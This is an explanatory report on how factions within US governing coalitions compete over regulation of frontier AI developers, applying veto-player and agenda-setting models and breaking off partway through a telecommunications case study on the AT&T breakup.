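# How factions inside US governing coalitions shape the regulation of frontier AI developers

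## Who decides on AI in Washington, and which factions compete

No single office in the United States regulates the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Congress can pass laws that bind them, the president and his agencies control exports, federal purchasing and many lawsuits, and the fifty states pass their own laws. Both political parties are divided over how to use these powers. Some Republicans and some Democrats want to break up the largest technology companies or take them to court. Others in both parties judge AI questions by their effect on the rivalry with China, and a wealthy group close to President Donald Trump wants the industry to grow with as few binding rules as possible. Predicting a decision on AI requires knowing which of these groups has the most influence in the office that will make it.

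A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks in many subjects. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google among the premier American laboratories. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, which is why this report focuses on American policy. Laws and orders from Washington apply to these companies directly, but they affect Chinese developers mainly through trade, by limiting the chips they can buy and the customers they can serve.

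A governing coalition is the set of elected officials, appointees, interest groups and donors through whom a party holds and uses power. According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. Brockman holds no public post, but a gift of that size makes him part of the coalition.

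A faction is a lasting group inside a coalition that wants a different policy from its partners and acts together to get it. Activists who lobby the same senators together on one bill after another are a faction, unlike a few senators who complain about data centers in interviews.

### The offices and who holds them

In December 2026 Republicans hold the presidency, the House and the Senate. Mike Johnson of Louisiana is speaker of the House, and John Thune of South Dakota leads a Senate majority of 53 to 47. Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3 and will take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. They had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats when AP published *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and the count has since risen to at least 260. House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for speaker by 251 votes to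 11 (Rosenberg 2026, *Jeffries Poised to Make History as Democrats Nominate Him for Speaker*), and he needs 218 votes in January. In the Senate, Democrats and two allied independents will have 56 seats. Chuck Schumer of New York will lead them after beating a challenge from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton 2026) describes as a progressive with more sweeping plans.

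Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto what the new Democratic majority passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will be about 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. They will also be four short of the 60 votes most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to prolong debate. In September, Basu thought agreement on federal AI rules was unlikely until early 2029, whoever won Congress. He saw the president as the obstacle, and the Democratic victory was not large enough to remove that obstacle.

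A federal statute is the broadest instrument for binding an AI company, but several narrower ones already exist:

- An executive order binds federal agencies. It reaches companies mostly through powers that earlier statutes gave those agencies, or through the government's purchases. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites a 2025 order under which the language models that the government uses must be politically neutral.
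- The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips.
- The Defense Department can shut a supplier out of military work, as it has tried to do with Anthropic.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can sue to stop a merger or end a monopoly, though a judge decides the case.
- States pass their own AI laws, which their attorneys general enforce, and towns and counties control the land on which data centers stand.

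Courts can overturn most of this. Voluntary promises are a separate category. On September 29, 2026, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. Franzen notes that the accord created no regulator and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had circulated language that went into it.

Trump's own officials disagree about how to use their powers. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported the split at the start of September. By the middle of that month, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). In October a new "super intelligence" task force (the administration's replacement term for "AI") was given the job of reconciling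 Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called fiercely divided. Personnel also matter a good deal. Susie Wiles coordinated the departments on AI for eight months as White House chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff upheavals then left.

### Three factions and a large middle

Forecasting AI policy starts with sorting the people who have a say in it. Three factions push for distinct policies, and a pro-business middle group is open to persuasion.

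Antitrust populists see concentrated corporate power as the main danger. They want governments to break up or sue dominant companies, and they want states to stay free to regulate them. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (The American Conservative, August 2026) lists lost jobs, an economy rebuilt around Big Tech, harm to children and local communities, and the memory of what globalization did to factory workers among the other worries of populists on the right. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is their best-known office-holder. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, warns of "technofeudalism", and the activist lawyer Mike Davis attacked a 2025 plan to suspend state AI laws as an "AI amnesty". Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas are their counterparts on the left. Sanders and Casar go furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable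 than people.

Votes are the populists' main resource. City Journal, which largely sympathizes with the technology industry, concedes that populists are the Republican base. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Populists have gained offices too, with Warren and Sanders both on Stanton's list of the new Senate leadership. But they lack detail, and even a sympathetic reader will find the right-wing skeptics' proposals on jobs vague. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor 2026) found Democratic leaders reluctant to take up the fight against Big Tech that their strategists were urging on them.

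National security hawks judge a policy by its effect on rivals, chiefly China, and on American military and cyber strength. Most of them like the AI industry but distrust some of its customers. The American Conservative puts the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute in this position, both friendly to AI and opposed to selling advanced chips to China. In the Senate, Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Jim Banks of Indiana have sponsored bills on chip sales, and Mark Warner of Virginia, a member of the Democratic leadership, has long served on the Intelligence Committee.

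The hawks draw their strength from their expertise and their positions in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the committees that write the annual defense bill. They have secret information that other factions cannot check, but no large popular following. They are possessive toward the AI companies. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* reports that the administration defended its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while it explored using the company's Mythos model against cyber threats. Hawks can also turn cautious. Mike Rogers, a former chair of the House Intelligence Committee and the losing Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that development must slow down so the government could catch up.

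Accelerationist investors are venture capitalists and technology executives who want faster AI development and few binding rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture firm a16z, are the leading donors, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", is the leading advocate. They expect AI to bring cures, cheap energy and growth, and they fear that any delay will hand the lead to China. They also argue that rules protect the companies that can afford to comply. When leaders of the big laboratories asked in September for a slower pace, Sacks replied that they were free to slow themselves down. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off the latest alarm, was "orchestrated".

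The investors are the smallest and richest of the groups. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to a network of political funds called Leading the Future, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, by Gage's account. This money did not win them the midterms. Funds on the investors' side spent $27.9 million, against $44.4 million from funds that favor safety rules or populist candidates, and all 11 politicians whom two of the populist funds tried to defeat lost. So many seats changed hands in November that the spending can't fully explain those losses. The investors' access to the president is a greater asset than their money. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, judged the alliance of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley remarkably durable, and Trump summed up the subject that month as "Whoever wins AI wins."

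The pro-business middle consists of the many officials who have no firm position on AI but lean towards business. On the right, it includes most elected Republicans, who usually side with the investors and make minor concessions. On data centers, for instance, they ask the owners to pay more for electricity and praise local control, but stop short of the limits that populists propose. In September, Speaker Johnson similarly repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium, but said he would hold a vote on AI rules "if we had the solution". The Democratic middle has no settled doctrine either, but it is harder to call pro-business. Mathis (2026) observes in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* that Democrats won while promising to rein in AI companies. In both parties, the middle has the numbers and the leadership posts but relies on others for expertise. The Foundation for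 American Innovation, a Washington policy group with a positive view of AI, is influential partly because it can talk to every camp on the right.

The table gives the policy each group would choose on five questions. Italics mark positions inferred from a group's general aims rather than from a stated position on AI companies.

| Question | Antitrust populists | National security hawks | Accelerationist investors | Pro-business middle |
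|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Keep them | *One federal standard, low priority* | One federal law to displace them | *A federal standard with exceptions* |
| Testing before release | Mandatory; some want a ban or pause | *Government access to models with military or cyber uses* | Voluntary at most | A narrow duty to test and report |
| Chip exports to China | *Against, from distrust of the chipmakers* | Restrict them | Split; Sacks favors sales | *Follow party leaders* |
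| Mergers | Block large ones, break up the biggest firms | *Judge by effect on China; keep foreign buyers out* | *Allow them, since investors profit from selling startups* | *Allow most* |
| Public ownership stakes | Split | *Accept them if they secure supply* | Split | *Reluctant, but will follow the president* |

Forecasters can rely on some rows more than others. The populists and the investors have publicly taken opposite positions on state laws. The middle's entry on testing is based on a plan from Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, under which companies would test for catastrophic risks and report them, but other members of the middle may want less. The merger row is mostly inference. Both the industry's critics and its supporters disagree among themselves about whether the government should own part of an AI company.

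### A different map of the right

The American Conservative divides the right differently, into three camps. The skeptics want to protect the existing order from rapid change. They come largely from the religious and populist parts of the right and include Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists, who include Sacks and Andreessen, support a federal law to displace state rules. The third and largest camp lies between them and includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. It is also the easiest to persuade, partly because many of its members know little about AI policy.

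The optimists correspond closely to the accelerationist investors, and the third camp to the Republican part of the pro-business middle. The skeptics are a broader group than the antitrust populists. For example, they include social conservatives who want to keep children away from chatbots but do not object to Google's size. These conservatives join the antitrust populists only to defend state law, and may not help them with a merger case.

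National security hawks have no camp of their own on that map, where chip exports appear as a dispute that cuts across the camps. This describes public argument on the right fairly, but it is a poor basis for forecasting because hawks have offices that can act on chips without waiting for agreement on the rest of AI policy. The map also leaves out Democrats, who will run the committees from January.

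Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was the chief Senate advocate of the 2025 plan to suspend state AI laws, so on that question he belongs with the investors. It is therefore doubtful that he sits in the middle, where the article puts him as someone who genuinely tries to balance competing interests.

Gage distinguishes six factions, including an AI safety faction whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its members don't fit neatly into any of the three factions. Many are donors and researchers outside government, and they want tests and limits because they fear the technology regardless of who owns it. They are allies of the populists, and of hawks who share Rogers's worry, on testing before release. A forecaster should factor in their money on that question but should not assume they will also spend it to support an antitrust case.

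### Rules for hard cases

A person's faction is best judged separately for each decision. Sacks, for example, wants light rules at home and chip sales to China, and he justifies both by the need to beat China. On state laws and testing he holds the investors' position. On chips he argues that customers abroad should depend on American technology, whereas the hawks want to deny China the chips. Classifying him as a hawk because he talks about beating China would therefore get his position on chip sales backwards. Such talk is a poor way to tell the factions apart, because nearly everybody on the right uses it.

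When people from different coalitions want the same thing, their reasons are worth recording too. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* that both men were calling for more oversight of AI. Both are antitrust populists, but they belong to different coalitions, which limits where they can help each other. Senators who listen to Bannon can vote with Sanders. Sanders has no standing at the White House, where Bannon has to win the argument within Trump's circle.

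Bannon's and Sanders's reasons also suggest where they would disagree. Bannon wants AI in the hands of people who have the country's interests at heart. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Joe Allen, an AI critic from Bannon's circle, told a hard-right audience in Dallas that data centers breed "algorithmic immigrants". Sanders wants a pause and a ban, with prison terms for violators. A bill that requires tests could keep the support of both men's followers, but one that creates a large new federal department probably could not.

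Votes, signatures and money deserve more weight than speeches, and anyone who has not yet committed through one of these is best left in the middle. For example, when Vice President J. D. Vance was asked in 2025 about the plan to suspend state AI laws, he said "I could kinda go both ways on this" and gave a reason for each side. California might impose rules that conservatives dislike, he said, but Tennessee should be able to protect its country musicians. Farrell, in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, takes Vance's repeated denials of a tension between cultural conservatives and technologists as good evidence that the tension is serious. Galbraith (2026), in the opinion piece *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats his more recent half-skepticism as an act for Republican voters after Trump.

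Even Vance's older statements point both ways. As a senator he warned that premature regulation could shield established companies from competition, an argument that appeals to both investors and populists. This places him between the two groups, and he will probably follow Trump while he serves under him. His access to the president will matter more than his tie-breaking vote in the Senate, which will rarely be needed with a majority of 56.

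AI companies are best understood as donors and advisers to the factions, and a company's requests are separate from its executives' private gifts. OpenAI's leaders joined the September calls for a slower pace. Its president and his wife are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, whose backers say that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. The American Conservative considers its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, probably the techno-optimists' most eloquent spokesman. OpenAI has no single position, so the useful evidence is which text its lobbyists supported on a particular bill or order. By that measure, a lab that asks Congress for mandatory testing is closer to the populists than to Sacks, who suspects it of wanting rules that hurt its competitors.

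### Factions or shifting alliances

A skeptic could say that Washington's AI politics has no real factions, only individuals who team up for one fight and separate before the next. Some evidence supports that view. The American Conservative calls its own camps broad tendencies and stresses that individuals move between them. City Journal concedes that its "tech Right" and "populist Right" are ideal types, full of personal and commercial feuds, and that Trump has no interest in ideological consistency. Rogers, a Senate candidate, changed his position because of one warning letter, and one departure left the White House without a coordinator. Knowing which individuals are involved may therefore predict more than knowing their factions.

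The same people have repeatedly taken the same sides in disputes over AI regulation. In 2025 Bannon and Davis fought a proposed suspension of state AI laws, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for compulsory testing of powerful models, while the White House was preparing a voluntary scheme that Trump then dropped. By September Bannon was again calling for oversight and Sacks was again resisting it. The investors and their opponents also have standing political funds, which people do not usually set up for a single vote. A group can also survive internal friction. Farrell points out that the conservative "fusionism" of the Cold War, which joined free-marketeers to traditionalists, lasted for decades despite the weak ties between them.

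A Republican's position on state AI laws is a good clue to his position on testing, because the populists and the investors have lined up the same way on both issues. It gives almost no clue to his position on chip exports or public ownership stakes. The hawks are the loosest of the three factions. They share a position on chips but agree on little beyond China, and they have no campaign fund to match those of the other two. A forecaster will do better on chips and ownership stakes by listing the relevant officials and checking what each has signed.

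## Finding where a decision is made and what happens if nobody acts

A list of officials and their positions becomes useful once a forecaster knows which of them can settle the matter. A senator may hold the deciding vote on a testing bill and have no say at all over a chip license. After sorting people into factions, the forecaster's second step is to put six questions to the dispute itself:

1. What exactly is the decision?
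2. Who can make it alone?
3. Who can block it?
4. What is the default outcome, meaning the policy that applies if nobody decides anything?
5. How closely is the public watching?
6. Is there a deadline, or a must-pass bill to which someone can attach the proposal?

The theory behind these questions is older than the current AI industry. Much of it comes from studies of school budgets, workplace safety and corporate takeovers. Researchers have tested some parts far better than others.

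### The proposal and the people who pay for it

Newspapers write about fights over AI regulation, but officials decide narrower matters, such as whether a company must give government testers a model before release. It helps to write the choice down in one sentence that names the office, the options and the date. "Will a law that requires frontier AI developers to test for catastrophic risks take effect before January 2029?" has a checkable answer, unlike "Will Congress get serious about AI?"

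The details also determine who joins the fight. James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups or on almost everybody. The table uses his names for the four combinations, as listed in *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), and bases the expected politics on the account of his work in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980). The last column applies the scheme to AI.

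| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | Expected politics | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everybody | Almost everybody | Majoritarian | Little lobbying; ideology matters | Tax money for AI safety research |
| A few | A few | Interest group | Two organized sides bargain, then reopen the bargain | Payment to publishers for training data |
| Almost everybody | A few | Client | Beneficiaries keep the matter out of view | A federal law that shields developers from state rules |
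| A few | Almost everybody | Entrepreneurial | Politicians attack a named villain and seek publicity | Mandatory testing before release |

On Wilson's account, a law that displaces state rules is most likely to pass when few voters notice it, while sponsors of mandatory testing need publicity. Wilson also expected these sponsors to resist compromise, because a softer bill loses its moral appeal. He did not think industry always writes its own rules, and one of his examples was the American consumer legislation of the 1960s, including car safety laws, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organized companies.

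The law professor Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows where the costs and benefits will fall, which is often the case with AI. If testing rules mainly protect the largest laboratories, as Sacks suspects, mandatory testing belongs in the third row of the table instead of the fourth. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* partly answers Schuck's question by describing the scheme as a sorting of *perceived* costs and benefits. A forecaster can learn what the parties believe from their letters and lobbying, and should expect the politics to change if those beliefs do.

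Enforcement clauses deserve as much attention as the rule itself. In a 1989 chapter, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that the fight over a policy continues in the design of the agency that carries it out. Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of unsigned reading notes with quotations from the chapter, lists what each side asks for. The winners know they may lose power later, so they want a detailed mandate, professional staff and few political appointees. The losers usually have enough votes to force a compromise, and they ask for appeals, formal assessments, chances to delay and openings for politicians to intervene. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration started with both kinds of clause. Labor unions wrote in provisions to force the agency to act, and business obtained a fragmented set of arrangements around it. In an AI testing law, the comparable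 clauses would cover who appoints the head of the testing office and whether a company can sue before it hands over a model.

Moe's account may attribute too much agency failure to sabotage. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of a book by Carrigan on regulatory failure, stresses that no single explanation covers every failed agency. For example, agencies with several purposes do worse than others, but some succeed. A protective design doesn't guarantee survival either. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) treats the relative durability of insulated agencies as a problem for presidents, but also records that the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999. Hostile clauses are a reason to expect weak enforcement, but a forecaster should also check the agency's budget and workload before relying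 on that expectation.

### What counts as a win

A faction wins a decision if the policy in force one year later is closer to that faction's stated position than to its rivals' positions. The forecaster has to record these positions beforehand, from bill texts, letters and votes, because factions tend to claim victory afterwards. A rule that a judge has suspended does not count as in force. The year starts on the day of the vote, signature or ruling. If a proposal dies without a decision, the year starts when its sponsors withdraw it or the Congress ends.

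Waiting a year before naming a winner avoids judging the outcome by an announcement. *Business lobbying under salience* (Kastner 2017) follows the financial industry's campaign against a European tax on financial transactions. The industry did badly at first, while the financial crisis kept public pressure high. As the crisis faded, the industry recovered and worked to weaken the proposal, helped by allies outside finance and by its claim to be defending broader social goals. Anyone who had named a winner at the start would have missed this recovery. Moe's theory also supports waiting, because he expected an agency's opponents to keep looking for chances to weaken it.

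Measuring the outcome after one year is a compromise, because a five-year result would reflect an election or two and several later decisions. But after one year an agency may still be writing the rule that Congress ordered, in which case the old policy remains in force and its defenders count as the winners. This biases the measure slightly towards whoever prefers inaction, usually the investors. A faction can also win without doing anything if its opponents fail to agree.

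### Deciding alone and blocking others

On some questions, a president can change policy at once by signing an order, leaving opponents to undo it. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, consider this ability to move first the defining feature of the modern presidency. Their examples include the Louisiana Purchase and the desegregation of the armed forces. To reverse an order, Congress must pass a bill and then get it past the president's veto, and it has overridden only about 7% of vetoes.

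Moe and Howell add that members of Congress seldom defend the institution and instead judge a presidential order by how it affects their constituents. A president therefore has the most freedom when few organized voters lose anything. An order about how agencies buy software fits that description better than one directed at a popular state law. The argument was still a theory when they published it, since they were still collecting data on presidential orders and the 7% figure counts vetoes rather than orders. Courts and tightly written statutes can also stop a president, though Moe and Howell doubted that either would do so often.

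When nobody can act alone, the next step is to list everyone who can block a decision. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, called them veto players, meaning individuals or groups who must agree before policy can change. For a federal law they are the House, the Senate and the president, unless Congress can override him. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, dropped from the list any player whose position lies between those of two others, because any change that both of them accept will also suit the one in the middle. Policy becomes harder to change as the distance between the outermost players grows.

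If this is right, Congress should pass fewer important laws when different parties hold the presidency and Congress. The political scientist David Mayhew counted the laws and found no significant difference. Tsebelis replied that the filibuster explains this result, because most important bills need minority-party votes even when one party holds the presidency and both chambers. Jones gave the same explanation in 1998. It is plausible, but it came after Mayhew's count. The practical lesson is to treat the sixtieth senator as a veto player from the start, and from January that senator will be a Republican on any Democratic bill.

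Tsebelis deliberately left courts and influential individuals out of his basic count of veto players. Both belong in the count for AI policy, because a judge can suspend an order that no member of Congress could stop, and a chief of staff can keep a draft from reaching the president's desk.

### The default outcome and the choice of proposal

Some policy always applies when nobody acts. If Congress passes no testing law, state laws and the companies' own promises govern testing. If chips need an export license and the Commerce Department does not issue one, they cannot legally be exported.

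The default also affects what people will agree to. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed an agenda setter, such as a school board or public works department, that proposes a budget voters can only accept or reject. If rejection means no money at all, voters will approve a much larger budget than they would have chosen. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one, and if the old one is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them considers too high.

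Few officials have such a monopoly. Legislators can amend, trade votes or wait for a better offer, and Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that they had left out bargaining, repeated votes and uncertainty about what voters want. They proposed a test using Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount without a vote. That amount grew by 6% a year from a base fixed in 1916, so by the 1970s it varied widely for reasons unrelated to current needs. If the theory holds, districts with a low base should spend more, since their voters face a worse default. If boards propose what the typical voter wants, the base should make no difference. The 1978 paper reported no results from this test, so it supports the logic of agenda setting without measuring the size of the effect.

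This example shows how the default, veto players and agenda setter combine. Suppose AI policy runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (every frontier model needs a license). The president's ideal is 15, and the ideal of the senator who would cast the sixtieth vote is 40. Each accepts a bill only if it is at least as close to their ideal as the default is. An agenda setter, such as a committee chair, chooses the bill's text. The example ignores veto overrides.

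Suppose first that the default is 10:

- The default is 5 points from the president's ideal, so he accepts anything from 10 to 20.
- It is 30 points from the sixtieth senator's ideal, so that senator accepts anything from 10 to 70.
- Both accept only texts from 10 to 20.
- A setter whose ideal is 30 picks 20, the nearest text that can pass. A setter at 60 also picks 20.

Now suppose that the states pass strict laws, which raise the default to 45:

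- The default is 30 points from the president's ideal, so he accepts anything from 0 to 45.
- It is 5 points from the senator's ideal, so that senator accepts only texts from 35 to 45.
- Both accept only texts from 35 to 45.
- A setter at 30 picks 35. A setter at 60 could do no better than 45, which applies anyway, and so prefers no bill.

With the low default, replacing a moderate committee chair with a strict one changes nothing, because the president's limit binds them both. The state laws raise the moderate chair's result by 15 points, which helps explain why the industry fights so hard to displace them. The state laws can also change which faction wins. If the investors have asked for 10, the hawks for 40 and the populists for 80, a policy of 20 is a win for the investors, while 35 or 45 is a win for the hawks.

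If the default is 0, either setter can obtain 30. As with the old bridge, a worse starting point produces a stronger bill. If the default is between 15 and 40, nobody can change it, because the president accepts only looser rules and the senator only stricter ones. A law enacted at 20 would therefore stay there until one of them changed their mind or left office.

The president can exploit this if he can act alone. With a default of 10, he could sign an order that sets policy at 15. No bill could then pass, and the setter would lose the chance to get 20. With strict state laws and a default of 45, he has no such option because an order cannot repeal a state's law.

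The example treats AI policy as one line, although a bill may combine tests that the hawks want with legal immunity that the investors want. It also assumes that the players know one another's limits exactly, whereas real negotiators guess and sometimes overreach. The president is indifferent between 10 and 20, so a careful setter would offer him slightly less than 20. The example has no courts, campaign donations or trades with other bills, and the House matters only if the setter sits there. Allowing for a veto override would weaken the president. Moe and Howell point out that simple models of this kind also err in the other direction, exaggerating Congress's ability to act at all, because hundreds of members have to coordinate and have other business.

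The example also takes the setter's ideal as given, although factions spend much of their effort on choosing the setter and supplying the text. DiSalvo (2022), in *Party Factions and American Politics*, counts 12 major factions between the Civil War and 2010 and argues that they can do more than whole parties to set the government's agenda. Another scholar would add the Tea Party, a conservative movement that arose around 2010, to his list. It ran challengers against sitting Republicans in primaries, and soon the threat of a challenge alone changed how incumbents behaved.

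DiSalvo himself raises the main reservation, which is that recent factions have had trouble changing how members of Congress vote. There is some evidence that they can. The political scientist Ruth Bloch Rubin studied 19 organized groups within the congressional parties from 1908 to 2014 and found that they can shift members' preferences through persuasion and joint work. Clarke, in *Essays on American Party Factions*, argues that organized blocs attract their own donors and activists, which weakens party leaders' hold over them. Persuasion works best on members without a fixed position, and many in the pro-business middle have none on AI. A forecaster should give more weight to whether a faction gets its text chosen than to its floor speeches.

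### How closely the public is watching

How much influence the companies gain from their expertise depends on public attention. The main finding of Culpepper (2010), *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that corporate managers lose influence over the rules on an issue as the public comes to care about it. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a technical subject that few voters follow. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that managers prevail in such disputes because they lobby better and legislators defer to them. He considers campaign donations less important, and the investors' poor return on their spending in the 2026 midterms is consistent with that view.

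An essay in American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The sample is skewed toward issues that voters notice, because those are often the ones on which business unites.

Business can sometimes gain from public attention, however. *Noisy business politics* (Keller 2018) examines how German lobbyists secured favorable treatment for bank loans to small and medium-sized companies after the financial crisis by drawing attention to the issue and widening the conflict. Keller thinks this works when business can present its case in terms that the public finds legitimate, which is easier for loans to small firms than for bankers' pay. Swiss business associations similarly persuaded voters that an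 inheritance tax would kill family-sized companies, although they lost other popular votes, on executive pay and immigration. In the AI debate, the investors are trying to find such terms when they talk about curing diseases and beating China.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, still thinks that quiet deals thrive, but he adds that populist politicians attack the deference to experts on which those deals depend. Business is also less united. Individual companies, above all the technology giants, now matter more than their associations, so a government can play them off against one another. When the British government imposed structural reform on its largest banks after the financial crisis, each bank began to defend its own position. Frontier AI developers already disagree about regulation, so the same could happen to them.

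Voters may care a great deal about AI but know nothing about a particular clause. The November exit poll, for instance, is little evidence of what they think about the computing threshold above which a chip needs an export license. Forecasters should look for polls on the specific provision, mentions of it in campaign advertising, and coverage outside the trade press. If they find none, the companies' lawyers probably have more influence than the national mood would suggest.

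### Deadlines and must-pass bills

Attaching a provision, or rider, to a must-pass bill changes the default outcome, because opponents may have to reject the whole bill to stop the rider. Presidents must likewise sign or veto the annual defense bill as it stands. Tsebelis notes that American presidents keep asking for a line-item veto, which would let them strike out single provisions.

In the worked example, where the default is 45, suppose the president and the sixtieth senator would each accept a text up to 10 points further from their ideal than the default is, rather than lose the defense bill. The president now accepts anything up to 55, and the senator accepts anything from 25 to 55. A setter at 60, who previously preferred no bill, can get 55. A setter at 30 gets 30 instead of 35. Both setters gain, so a faction that controls the text of a must-pass bill has a strong reason to use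 it, whichever direction it wants to move policy.

Whoever attaches an AI provision to the defense bill has limited leverage, because they need the bill to pass too. Leaders often drop a rider that endangers the larger bill, and a chamber can vote one out, as the Senate did in 2025 with the plan to suspend state AI laws. This leverage depends on who could remove the provision, at what stage, and whether removing it would require a public vote.

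Deadlines work in the same way when they make the default worse for somebody. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to proposals in the 1970s to end federal programs automatically unless Congress renewed them. The sponsors wanted to cut spending, but Romer and Rosenthal suspected that popular agencies would gain, because committees short of time would accept a generous budget rather than let a program lapse. An AI law that expires on a fixed date would give similar leverage to whoever drafts the renewal. A date on which nothing changes, such as a task force's report deadline, gives nobody leverage.

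## Telecommunications: the AT&T breakup, ZTE and Ligado

This section applies the six questions to three telecommunications decisions: the breakup of AT&T in the early 1980s, a reprieve for the Chinese equipment maker ZTE in 2018, and the 2020 approval of Ligado's wireless network, which the Pentagon feared would disrupt the Global Positioning System (GPS). In all three, Republicans who put national security first fought other Republicans and lost the main decision, but won smaller concessions. Ligado's network never launched.

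### AT&T, 1974 to 1984

By the 1970s AT&T was the largest company in the world. It dominated long-distance calling, controlled local telephone companies across most of the country, made their equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and ran Bell Laboratories. Rivals such as MCI could carry calls between cities but needed AT&T's local lines to reach people's homes. On November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T as an illegal monopoly and asked a court to split it up. Kauper, who headed the department's Antitrust Division, filed the suit in the disorder that followed Watergate, while President Gerald Ford was traveling in Japan. He recalls in *The AT&T Case* (Kauper 2009) that officials at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency meant to regulate the company, privately called it "unregulatable".

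The AT&T trial began on January 15, 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan took office, and much of his cabinet wanted to stop it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the attorney general on February 21 that control of the country's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. In April his deputy explicitly asked for the case to be dismissed. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) quotes both letters. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought Congress should make telephone policy, and his officials wanted an intact AT&T to compete with Japan, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

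Lawyers from Defense, Commerce and three other agencies then formed a working group that did not include the Justice Department. The group unanimously recommended that Justice drop the suit, according to briefing papers for a June 12 cabinet meeting (Reagan Library, 1981). Its members wanted a new law to deregulate the industry and believed Congress would not pass one while the case was pending.

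The decision fell to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had just taken over the Antitrust Division, because the attorney general, William French Smith, and his deputy had past ties to AT&T and had to recuse themselves. Baxter rejected a nearly finished settlement under which AT&T would have given up three local companies and 40% of Western Electric, and told reporters he would "litigate it to the eyeballs". In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*, by Baxter, Brown and colleagues, Baxter remembers AT&T's lawyer asking in April what would end the case. Baxter told him to spin off all the local companies, and the lawyer laughed. Charles Brown, then AT&T's chairman, says in the same discussion that nobody else in the government could sign an agreement and make it stick.

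Reagan could still have ordered a dismissal. Kauper believes that almost the whole cabinet, and probably Reagan too, favored one. But White House officials remembered the scandal over the Nixon administration's settlement with another company, ITT, and the chief of staff, James Baker, worried about how a presidential order would look. The cabinet committee pressed Reagan to act before the trial judge, Harold Greene, ruled on AT&T's request to throw out the case. Reagan did not act, and Greene rejected the request on September 11 in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (Greene 1981). He found that the government's evidence showed antitrust violations, and AT&T would now have to rebut that evidence. A dismissal after this ruling would have looked like a favor to a company that was losing its case.

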